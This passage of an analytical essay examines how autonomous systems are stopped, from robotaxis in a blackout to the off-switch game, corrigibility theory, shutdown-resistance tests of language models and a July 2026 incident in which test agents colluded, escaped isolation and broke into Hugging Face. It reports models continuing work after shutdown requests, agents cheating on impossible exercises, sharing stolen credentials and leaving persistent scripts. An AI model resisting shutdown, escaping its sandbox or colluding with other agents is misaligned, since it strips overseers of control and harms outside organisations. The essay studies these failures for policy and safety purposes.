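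A remote order also depended on the cars being able to receive it. The blackout disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic signals, and Smith points out that if all wireless links had failed, the cars could have received no remote help. He also considers whether the cars' software rejected what the remote staff suggested, or whether Waymo prioritized requests poorly. He noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to fix if staff handle each car separately. Waymo's account of a backlog best fits the explanation that it prioritized requests poorly.

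Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the human checks that Waymo introduced out of caution when its fleet was smaller, so safety now depends more on the software being right. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage was a reason to regulate how operators use remote assistance. A representative of the Teamsters union, which opposes wider approval of autonomous vehicles in California, told Fortune (2025) that stalled cars endanger both their passengers and other road users. The records of that day show delays and obstruction rather than injuries, but more people would need ambulances in an earthquake.

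### Counting claims by the mile

Motor insurers can measure the risk from driverless cars because it has a natural unit, claims per mile driven, which they can compare with the rate for human drivers. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison, written by staff at Waymo and Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers). It uses the liability claims from 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. The human rate comes from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles, adjusted to the areas where Waymo operates.

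| Type of claim | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Modern cars have automatic braking and other aids, so the researchers made a second comparison with human drivers in recent models. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries.

Two injury claims is a small number, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap with human drivers. If Waymo's true average over that distance were seven claims, about a quarter of the human figure, it would see two or fewer only about 3% of the time. An earlier study by the same group, covering 3.8 million miles, found no injury claims where human drivers would have had about four. That result was encouraging but far less informative, mostly because it covered fewer miles.

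A better reason for caution is that Waymo, which has an interest in the result, supplied half the research team. Both injury claims were also still open, and others could be filed later. The sample is also too small to reveal much about deaths, which occur among human drivers roughly once in 80 million miles. However, Waymo's cars mostly stayed off motorways, where crashes per mile are less common, so in that respect the comparison probably understated their safety. A newer study by Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025), also connected with Waymo, counted crashes instead of claims over 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had.

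The larger problem for an insurer is that a claims rate per mile reflects losses on ordinary days, so years of low claims would give little warning of correlated losses. The blackout showed that many cars running the same software can fail on the same afternoon. Liability claims also miss some kinds of harm. If a robotaxi holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes, the delay enters the claims record only if somebody sues.

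### What a general-purpose agent lacks

These rules are workable because the systems they cover have narrow tasks. A trading algorithm sends orders, each with a price and a quantity that a simple check can compare with a limit, and a driverless car only drives. An engineer can list most of what either should never do and test for it beforehand. The wholesaler's agent, by contrast, writes letters, edits accounts and moves money in a single night, and its owner may give it another job next week. The EU can require a trading firm to test its systems at twice their busiest volume, but no comparable number would define an adequate test for an agent whose work keeps changing.

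A trading firm sends its orders through connections to known venues, and a robotaxi company knows where its cars are. An AI agent is about as easy to find while it stays on one company's servers, but harder to find once it has spread beyond them.

Exposure is much harder to measure for software agents than for cars. Miles are a reasonable measure of a car's chance to do harm because most are similar enough to average. But an agent may send a customer a reminder with one action and pay a million dollars with the next. Counting actions, hours or computing time would treat the two alike, which is partly why insurance for software agents is difficult to price.

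A single car can usually hurt only the people near it, whereas trading firms have to build limits on their losses. Knight's $2 million limit was sound, but nobody had connected it to the router. The wholesaler could use a similar limit for the part of the agent's work that resembles trading. The bank could refuse any refund above $500, and stop all refunds once the night's total reached $10,000, whatever the agent requested. No equivalent limit exists for a letter that gives away a customer's private details, or for a deleted set of accounts.

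## Whether an AI system will let itself be switched off

The bank's limit on refunds works without the agent's cooperation, and so does revoking the agent's password. Other stops are weaker because they depend partly on what the agent does. Some are only messages to halt, which the agent has to read and follow. Others act from outside, but an agent with wide access to a company's computers might be able to disable them. Researchers have studied how agents behave in these cases with mathematical models of a rational machine and laboratory tests of real AI models.

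The mathematical work starts from the observation that a machine can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct, because almost any task is more likely to get done if the machine keeps running. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a rational machine would not disable its off switch. In their model, a robot moves first and can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or defer to the human. If it defers, it announces a proposed action and waits for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

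The robot's only aim is to do what is valuable to the human. The proposed action is worth U to her, which may be negative, and switching the robot off is worth zero. She can judge whether U is positive, but she can't write her preferences down for the robot, which has only a probability for each possible value of U.

Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U weighted by those probabilities. If the human permits the action only when U is positive, deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], because she turns every bad outcome into zero. The robot compares this with the better of its other two options:

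gain from deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain is never negative. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks that U could turn out either way.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent has prepared a batch of refunds. It assigns a 60% probability to having read the rule on duplicate payments correctly and 40% to having misread it. The refunds are worth +10 to the firm if the agent read the rule correctly and −10 if it didn't. A clerk who knows the rule is available to check.

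| Agent's choice | Refunds correct (60%) | Refunds wrong (40%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue them at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the clerk | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring gains the agent 4, which equals the loss the clerk is expected to prevent. The agent has a reason to leave the switch working because it can learn something about U from the clerk's decision. It would learn nothing about U from a random power cut, so it would gain nothing by allowing one.

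The clerk may make mistakes, however. If the clerk gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not the refunds are correct, deferring is worth 6 − 10e. That is 5 at an error rate of 10%, and 2 at 40%, which is the same as acting at once. Above 40%, the agent does better by bypassing the clerk.

An agent that is certain the refunds are correct expects 10 from issuing them and 10 from asking a clerk who never errs, so it gains nothing by deferring. If the clerk errs even 1% of the time, deferring is worth 9.9, so the agent issues the refunds without asking. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the agent defers only if the clerk's error rate is lower than the agent's own estimate of its chance of being wrong. For example, an agent that is 95% sure will defer to a clerk who errs less than 5% of the time.

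When the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain, an agent has reason to defer even to a fairly unreliable human. If the refunds have a 99% chance of being worth +10 and a 1% chance of costing the firm 500, deferring is worthwhile as long as the clerk errs less than about a third of the time. This protection works only if the agent gives the possible loss its proper weight, and an agent that has misunderstood its task may well fail to do so.

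Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think a machine should always defer to a person who tries to switch it off. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which would be more dangerous if the toddler could reach an off switch. Designers also can't just make a machine as unsure as possible. In the paper's simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified deferred more readily but produced less value, and the loss grew when it had more actions to choose from.

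### How far the result reaches

The main result of *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the human chooses perfectly. For humans who err, the paper assumes, for mathematical convenience, that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that the human makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and replaces them with a general solution, in which the robot's choice depends on five statistics of its beliefs and, as before, of the human's errors.

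In the original game, the human is also the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines a related problem caused by private information. If the wholesaler's agent has read a letter from the bank that the clerk hasn't seen, it may expect her to block a refund that she would have wanted had she read it. Giving each side more information does not reliably help, since it can make the machine defer either more or less.

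An older, more basic objection is that a machine can be unsure what people want and still be sure about how to find out. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagine a machine designed to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It would study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist if they tried to switch it off to stop it drugging them. Its uncertainty about which drug to use would not lead it to question its goal, which the programmers defined wrongly.

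The game also describes a machine that explicitly weighs probabilities and values. Developers do not build language models that way, so the result is better read as advice to designers than as a prediction about the wholesaler's agent.

### Corrigibility and the trouble with indifference

Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must also not deceive or manipulate them, should repair safety measures that break or at least report the damage, and must preserve the programmers' control over any new systems it creates. Soares and colleagues study the simplest case, a machine with a shutdown button, and ask what goals would make it shut down when the button is pressed but not try to influence whether anyone presses it.

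An obvious approach is to reward the machine for its normal work while the button is unpressed, and for shutting down once somebody presses it. The difficulty is choosing the second reward. Take a machine whose normal work is worth 10 and which faces a 50% chance that someone will press the button. By giving up one unit of its normal work it can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. The table shows the average reward it can expect:

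| Reward for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Makes pressing less likely | Makes pressing more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.5 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 20 | 11.1 | 27.9 |

A machine has no reason to interfere with its shutdown only if the reward for being shut down matches the value of its normal work. It uses resources to prevent shutdown if the reward is too low, and to bring it about if the reward is too high. In the second case, a machine that can't reach the shutdown button might do harm so that the programmers press it.

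The value the machine expects from carrying on changes as it works, so the reward for shutting down has to change too. Stuart Armstrong proposed a correction called utility indifference. On shutdown, the machine receives a bonus equal to the value it would have expected from carrying on, minus the value it expects from shutting down without the bonus. It then expects the same total in both cases and will not give up any reward to change the odds of being shut down.

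Soares and colleagues proved that a machine made indifferent to shutdown by this method will also sacrifice nothing to keep its shutdown working. If the wholesaler's agent could save a second by creating a sub-agent that ignores stop commands, it would do so, because the correction compensates it for the damage this does to a later shutdown. *Human Control* (2023), a later formal treatment, counts a system as shut down only if its sub-agents have stopped too, so indifference is not enough to ensure shutdown under its definition.

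The correction also rewards gambling. In the paper's example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the machine on heads and nothing on tails, an average of 5. The machine could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands on tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the formula gives carrying on a value of 10 and raises the compensation for shutdown to 10 as well. This doubles the machine's expected reward without improving anything. A more capable system with the same incentive could take wild risks and arrange to be shut down whenever they failed.

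Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this approach can at best make a machine indifferent to being switched off, while their uncertain robot has a reason to leave the switch alone. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends building a machine whose goal is to be shut down. If such a machine escaped human control and could reach its off button, it would switch itself off, ending the escape. Soares and colleagues had already objected that such a machine would manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein considers this problem manageable, but it is still a concern when the agent has access to a company's bank account.

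Even if an AI system had a perfect incentive to accept shutdown, someone would still have to define a safe state for it to shut down into. Soares and colleagues ask whether a machine constructing a building should give up control of its cranes immediately or keep parts of itself running for days to dismantle its work, and leave the question open.

### Learning from interruptions

A machine that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid interruptions without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a worker has to switch the robot off and carry it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for outdoor work is therefore only 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, even though its owner still prefers it to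 fetch the boxes. A robot that could reach its off button might learn to disable it for the same reason.

The solution is to keep interruptions from affecting what the robot learns about the task. During an interruption, the operator's commands replace the robot's own choices. Orseau and Armstrong call a robot safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still learns to act as though no more will come.

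Some learning methods already have this property. Q-learning updates the robot's estimates as if it will take the best available action next, even if an operator is about to make it do something else. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes, so interruptions distort its estimates. A small change fixes this by making Sarsa learn, during interruptions, from the action the robot would have chosen. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealized learner that can cope with any predictable, computable environment.

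These proofs require the robot to keep exploring indefinitely, and early in its training some attempts to interrupt it must fail at random so that it can explore enough. The designers must also have given it the right reward, which Soares and colleagues doubted designers could do. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether the result extends to all learning methods, and they name policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Much of the reinforcement learning that developers apply to language models is of this kind.

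An agent that acts as though it will never be interrupted can also be unhelpful. A company that switches its agent off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night wants the agent to leave the accounts in order by then. Orseau and Armstrong recognize that planned interruptions may need a completely different method.

### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley generalized the problem in 2024. He wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His theorems show that these aims conflict under seemingly harmless assumptions.

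*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the first theorem and its six assumptions. Five concern ordinary consistency: the agent's preferences form a coherent order, they don't change with the other options available, the agent prefers a higher chance of a better result, it doesn't care how probability is divided between equally good results, and it plans by predicting its own later choices. The sixth is that the agent judges tampering with the shutdown button only by its consequences and has no objection to the tampering itself.

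When such an agent can influence the shutdown button, it will reliably try to keep the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects while running to what it expects after shutdown. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to get the button pressed. It leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two. Thornley's further theorems show that such agents will often interfere even when they must give something up to do so.

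Thorstad objects to the sixth assumption. His dog would normally rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but it drops it when he tells it to, because the request changes what the dog prefers. An AI agent could likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when a person asks it to. The request is evidence that continuing may be harmful, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will not treat obeying and ignoring them as equal.

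Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to be averse to tampering. Thorstad replies that this matters only if the agent is already inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop, which nobody has shown. His criticism has force against threats to humanity's survival, which are his concern. It is less reassuring about the wholesaler's agent, which could give considerable weight to people's wishes and still finish a batch of refunds before stopping.

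Thornley proposes removing the preference that causes the trouble. His ideal agent prefers one course of action to another only if both last equally long. It would rather collect ten payments in an hour than five, but it has no preference between running for one hour and running for three, so it has no reason to try to run for longer. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents towards this ideal in gridworlds, small board-like puzzles in which an agent moves between squares and collects coins. According to Thorstad, the agents learned to choose among the possible lengths almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within each one.

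An agent that is indifferent to how long it runs does worse when longer runs are more valuable, as they often are. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100, an ordinary agent takes the long run. An agent that picks each length half the time averages 50.5 coins, and the gap widens without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues are aware of this drawback. A company might accept it in a dangerous system, but would be unlikely to buy a bookkeeping agent that was indifferent to whether it had time to finish the books.

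### Palisade's tests and the dispute over them

These theorems don't show what an existing language model will do. The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, an AI safety group, which published its first results in 2025. Its later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials.

Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it learned that its next request would trigger a shutdown. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad's summary, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow the shutdown.

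These high rates show mainly that a model told to finish a task tends to finish it. Trials in which users told the model in their message to allow the shutdown are more useful. In those trials, GPT-5's rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's was still 72%. Grok 4 resisted in 67% of trials when the user made clear that it should stop even with work unfinished, and in 2% when the user gave the shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

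Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a short investigation of the same test, proposed an innocent explanation. Based on the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out as it worked, the paper concluded that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. The resistance disappeared once the prompt stated that allowing the shutdown took priority.

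Thorstad reports two further results from the DeepMind work, which covered three leading models. Resistance fell to zero when the prompt included instructions on what the model had to do to allow the shutdown. It also fell to zero when the prompt included the reason for the shutdown, that a more capable system would replace the model. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more when given that reason.

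Palisade answers the ambiguity argument with trials from an earlier post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. The trials used increasingly explicit instructions, including one that the model "MUST" allow the shutdown even if it had not completed the task. Clearer instructions reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted.

DeepMind has the better explanation of the cause. The rates vary greatly with wording, and the models seem to pay too much attention to the task. But the practical problem remains, because an operator who asked Grok 4 in plain language to accept a shutdown would have seen it carry on in about seven trials out of ten. Companies would normally put a rule about shutdown in the system prompt, the standing instructions they give a model before any user writes to it. Palisade also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction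 when it was placed there.

Thorstad adds that the experiment used only one kind of task, in which carrying on did no significant harm, and that the persistent resistance came largely from one of the thirteen models. The results therefore show that resistance can occur and that instructions affect it, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a commercial agent would resist.

### Seven models in 2026

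A newer test, in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026), covers more realistic work. The researchers took recordings of AI agents doing software jobs, inserted a shutdown request partway through each one, and asked a model to continue from there. The recordings came from two standard sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents.

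The study tested seven models on 50 recordings from each source, with six versions of the shutdown request at ten points, for a total of 63,000 trials. The requests ranged from a plain "Stop now, please" to a notice that the job had nearly used up its budget. Models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorized operator. A model failed if it refused, asked to postpone the shutdown, or kept working.

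On average, requests failed 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer conversations, but the rates varied widely. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that anyone can download and run, failed 0.9% of the time on SWE-bench and 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. In the developer conversations, it failed 18.2% of the time when the request was a plain order to stop.

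Doubt about who sent the request explains only some of the failures. In the developer conversations, about 61% of failures came after the model had confirmed that the signature was genuine. Models often said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% near the start of a recording to 6.1% near the end. Some models treated a budget warning as a reason to hurry.

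Biyani and colleagues also ran trials without any signature check, and others in which the shutdown request was a fake hidden in a file that the model read during its work. In the hidden-request trials, the right response was to ignore it. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Obeyed a fake request |
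|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

When requests carried no signature, the models that most readily obeyed a genuine one also tended to obey a fake one. Training a model to stop at any mention of shutdown would improve its score in the middle columns, but would also let anyone who could insert a sentence into a spreadsheet sabotage the model. The agent that shut itself down for a stranger who had changed their display name had this weakness.

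The failures are also easy to miss. In 77% of the failures in trials without a signature check, the model carried on with the task without refusing or asking for a delay. A monitor that searched the agent's messages for refusals would have caught fewer than a quarter of all failures in those trials.

The exact rates should be treated with caution. In the two sets of programming tasks, the models responded to recordings and nobody executed their commands, so the trials measure what a model would do next, not whether a running job stopped. Some failures were also technicalities. In the developer conversations, 18.5% of the failing responses that the researchers classified agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. Each model received only 32 fake requests, so small differences in the last column mean little.

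### What a law can ask for

A legislator could require developers to run tests like these and publish the results. A statement that a model "accepts shutdown" would be of little use, since Fable 5's failure rate on the same tasks was 0.0% with a signature check and 23.0% without one. A useful report would give the model's version and tools, the exact wording of the request and where it appeared, whether the model could verify the sender, and how many trials it failed. It would also have to define failure, because asking for two minutes to finish a batch is very different from disabling a switch. The same question of definition arises under the AI Kill Switch Act, which has a clause on sabotage of shutdown.

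Even a perfect score leaves some risk. Four of the seven models never failed in the developer conversations, in 3,000 trials each. If the trials were independent, each model's true failure rate would probably be below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 failures in a million shutdown requests. But the trials reused 50 conversations. If failures depend mostly on the kind of job, the effective sample size is closer to 50, and a model with no failures in these trials could still fail in almost 6% of jobs.

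Tests may not reveal how a system will behave in situations they don't cover. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar showed mathematically that a system could behave perfectly in training and still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new setting. Their result assumes that the system is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. Thorstad finds this implausible because current models apply what they have learned to new cases, so one that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. He is right that the assumption is too strong, and passing a test is some evidence of how a system will behave elsewhere. But Qwen's failure rate on one set of programming tasks was thirteen times its rate on another, which suggests that the lessons carry over unevenly.

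A model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. Outside judges found the developer conversations significantly harder to identify as tests than the standard programming tasks, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A more capable model may be better at telling tests from real use. Trials of one model answering one request also don't cover several agents working together, as in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

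A law can therefore demand evidence about a particular model under stated conditions, and new tests when the model, its tools or its instructions change, much as ESMA expects of trading firms. It cannot obtain proof of how the model will behave next year in a job that nobody has tested. The wholesaler should still tell its agent clearly to accept shutdown, and give it a way to verify the order. The wholesaler should also keep the power to revoke the bank password somewhere the agent can't reach, so that it can stop payments even if the agent keeps running.

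## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face: how long it took to stop

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of the model host Hugging Face. OpenAI did not begin stopping its tests until 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. The laboratory tests of shutdown do not measure this kind of delay, because they all begin with somebody telling an agent to stop.

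Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone at the company knew whose agents were responsible. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report that gives the times of many of the events to the minute. On the same day Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what the agents did and why, based on about 1,300 of their transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

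### A weekend in July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some exercises appear to be impossible, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, with its cyber safeguards switched off.

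| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to the tests, and they let the run continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes a compromised internal system offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first gives agents confidential data |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own commands on a Hugging Face server |
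| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last attacker action that Hugging Face could recover |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI points to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were the likely attackers |
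| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one last version of the research model |

The last action came 57 hours and 36 minutes after the first leak. Its time comes from Hugging Face's later reconstruction, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. In that period Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, decided what to do and locked the agents out, but its July disclosure does not give separate times for these steps. An AI-based monitoring system raised the alarm by connecting signals that meant little individually. The attack began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

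Like the wholesaler's bank, Hugging Face could refuse the agents' requests but could not switch the agents off. It revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected servers, which worked. One agent whose key had expired considered obtaining another but decided to wait.

To find out what had happened, Hugging Face gave AI models a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. It first tried commercial hosted models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

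### The stop that nobody ordered

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, but they think an outside process probably terminated them, since the agents had not mentioned any shared deadline. The investigators' AI tools ranked eleven agents as the main coordinators of the attack, and all eleven had stopped running by early that morning.

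After the shutdown removed the lead agents and many of the others, the attack slowed but went on for almost 37 more hours. That gave the remaining agents time to do serious damage. They collected credentials from Hugging Face servers in four cloud regions and downloaded private source code.

One reason is that the message board preserved what the agents had learned, so ending one agent's run did not remove its contribution to the group's work. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same exercise and a larger computing budget, which then directed hundreds of others. Some agents left scripts that sent information to the board after their runs had ended.

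Several agents also risked or ended their own runs in experiments that could help only the others. One agent urged another to go ahead because the result would "save hundreds". In Palisade's tests, by contrast, a model resisted shutdown in order to finish its own task. Agents that accept shutdown individually can still be hard to stop as a group.

### How long each step took at OpenAI

The next table applies the five steps of a successful stop to OpenAI, starting the clock at the first leak from Hugging Face.

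| Step | When OpenAI completed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Alert on 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| Deciding | Responders begin stopping the tests, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Reaching every copy | Last version of the model shut down, 29 July | About 10 days |
| Halting | No separate time published | Unknown |
| Safe state | An administrator account made by an agent deleted, 20 July, 00:55 | At least 7 hours 18 minutes after stopping began |

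The eight-day figure makes OpenAI's detection look better than it was, because the alert had nothing to do with Hugging Face. It concerned agents in later tests that were breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files those agents had stored. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover the Hugging Face intrusion if agents had not later broken into its own systems.

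The figure for deciding includes the time responders needed to trace the alert to the tests. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents were reading 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. By 15:59 the agents had full control of one of the underlying machines. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began to stop the tests, an agent solved its assigned exercise.

OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, and by 23 July staff had reported that everything running on the research model's family was shut down. That report was wrong, even though OpenAI controlled these systems and was looking for the copies. On 25 July the company stopped all training and inference of the model and others derived from it, and on 29 July it shut down another version that had been handling a little traffic.

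*Reaching a safe state.* On 13 July agents stole a key that let them issue themselves administrator passes to an internal OpenAI system, and they left copies that others could read. On 19 July agents running on a different model found the copies and also became administrators. Stopping the original agents would not have prevented this unless someone had also deleted the copies or made them unusable.

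### Would a better switch have helped?

The chances to protect Hugging Face came before the attack on 11 July. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using an internal system as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

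After the outage on 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the same internal system. The system went offline that day, and the company revoked the agents' credentials. Within two days, it had blocked the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood that agents were cooperating across separate tests.

If 27 June is taken as the start, OpenAI noticed the problem before Hugging Face was harmed, and the decision to stop took 22 days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) judges that the incident response failed. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier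 response.

A shutdown switch was available on 27 June, but staff saw no reason to use it, so a faster one would have made no difference. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, two members of Congress cited the intrusion as an example when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, though whether the bill would cover an internal test depends on its wording.

OpenAI's change to the default for such decisions is more promising. When a serious alert reaches its safety, security and research teams, they are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The activity on 27 June was real, so under this rule the responders would have been expected to pause the run. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

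OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. With exactly 24 hours' warning, and if the teams had used their full half hour, the pause would have begun 23 and a half hours before the first leak. But the warning time is OpenAI's own estimate, made after it knew what to look for, and the pause time assumes that the people on duty would have followed the rule.

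Better shutdown tools would have been most useful on 19 July, when Hugging Face had already been free of the agents for almost six days. If responders had been able to find and halt tests across OpenAI by type of agent or exercise within two hours of the alert, they could have stopped the agents before they read the 956 secrets. OpenAI was still developing a tool for this in August.

### Three other delays

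In June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, between 32 and 91 days later depending on the exact dates. Even 32 days is nearly four times as long as OpenAI took to learn of the Hugging Face intrusion. Agents in the July tests ran for hours or days. If the June run was similar, it had ended well before OpenAI learned of it, and there was nothing left to shut down.

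Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, the first in April. The disclosure came between 91 and 120 days after the first breach, though Anthropic must have found out before it told the public. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and that the package ran on 15 systems. Switching off the model would not have removed the package from those systems.

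OpenAI responded much more quickly in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got around a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI halted the run, and by 25 September it had reported the episode and announced a wider pause. The halt therefore took at most five days and may have taken far less. This fits OpenAI's claim that its monitoring has improved, but one detected case is weak evidence, because nobody can count the cases it missed.

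### Did the agents do as they were told?

Adam Thierer, a critic of kill-switch mandates, argues that the system did what OpenAI directed it to do and that the intrusion was a security failure. Similarly, Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the intrusion "a containment failure with the safeties turned off" (quoted in Saunders, *AIPolitics 25*), and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

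Much of the evidence supports them. OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The 898 exercises included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board. Training had also rewarded the research model for getting around obstacles in ways its developers did not intend. In a later experiment, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

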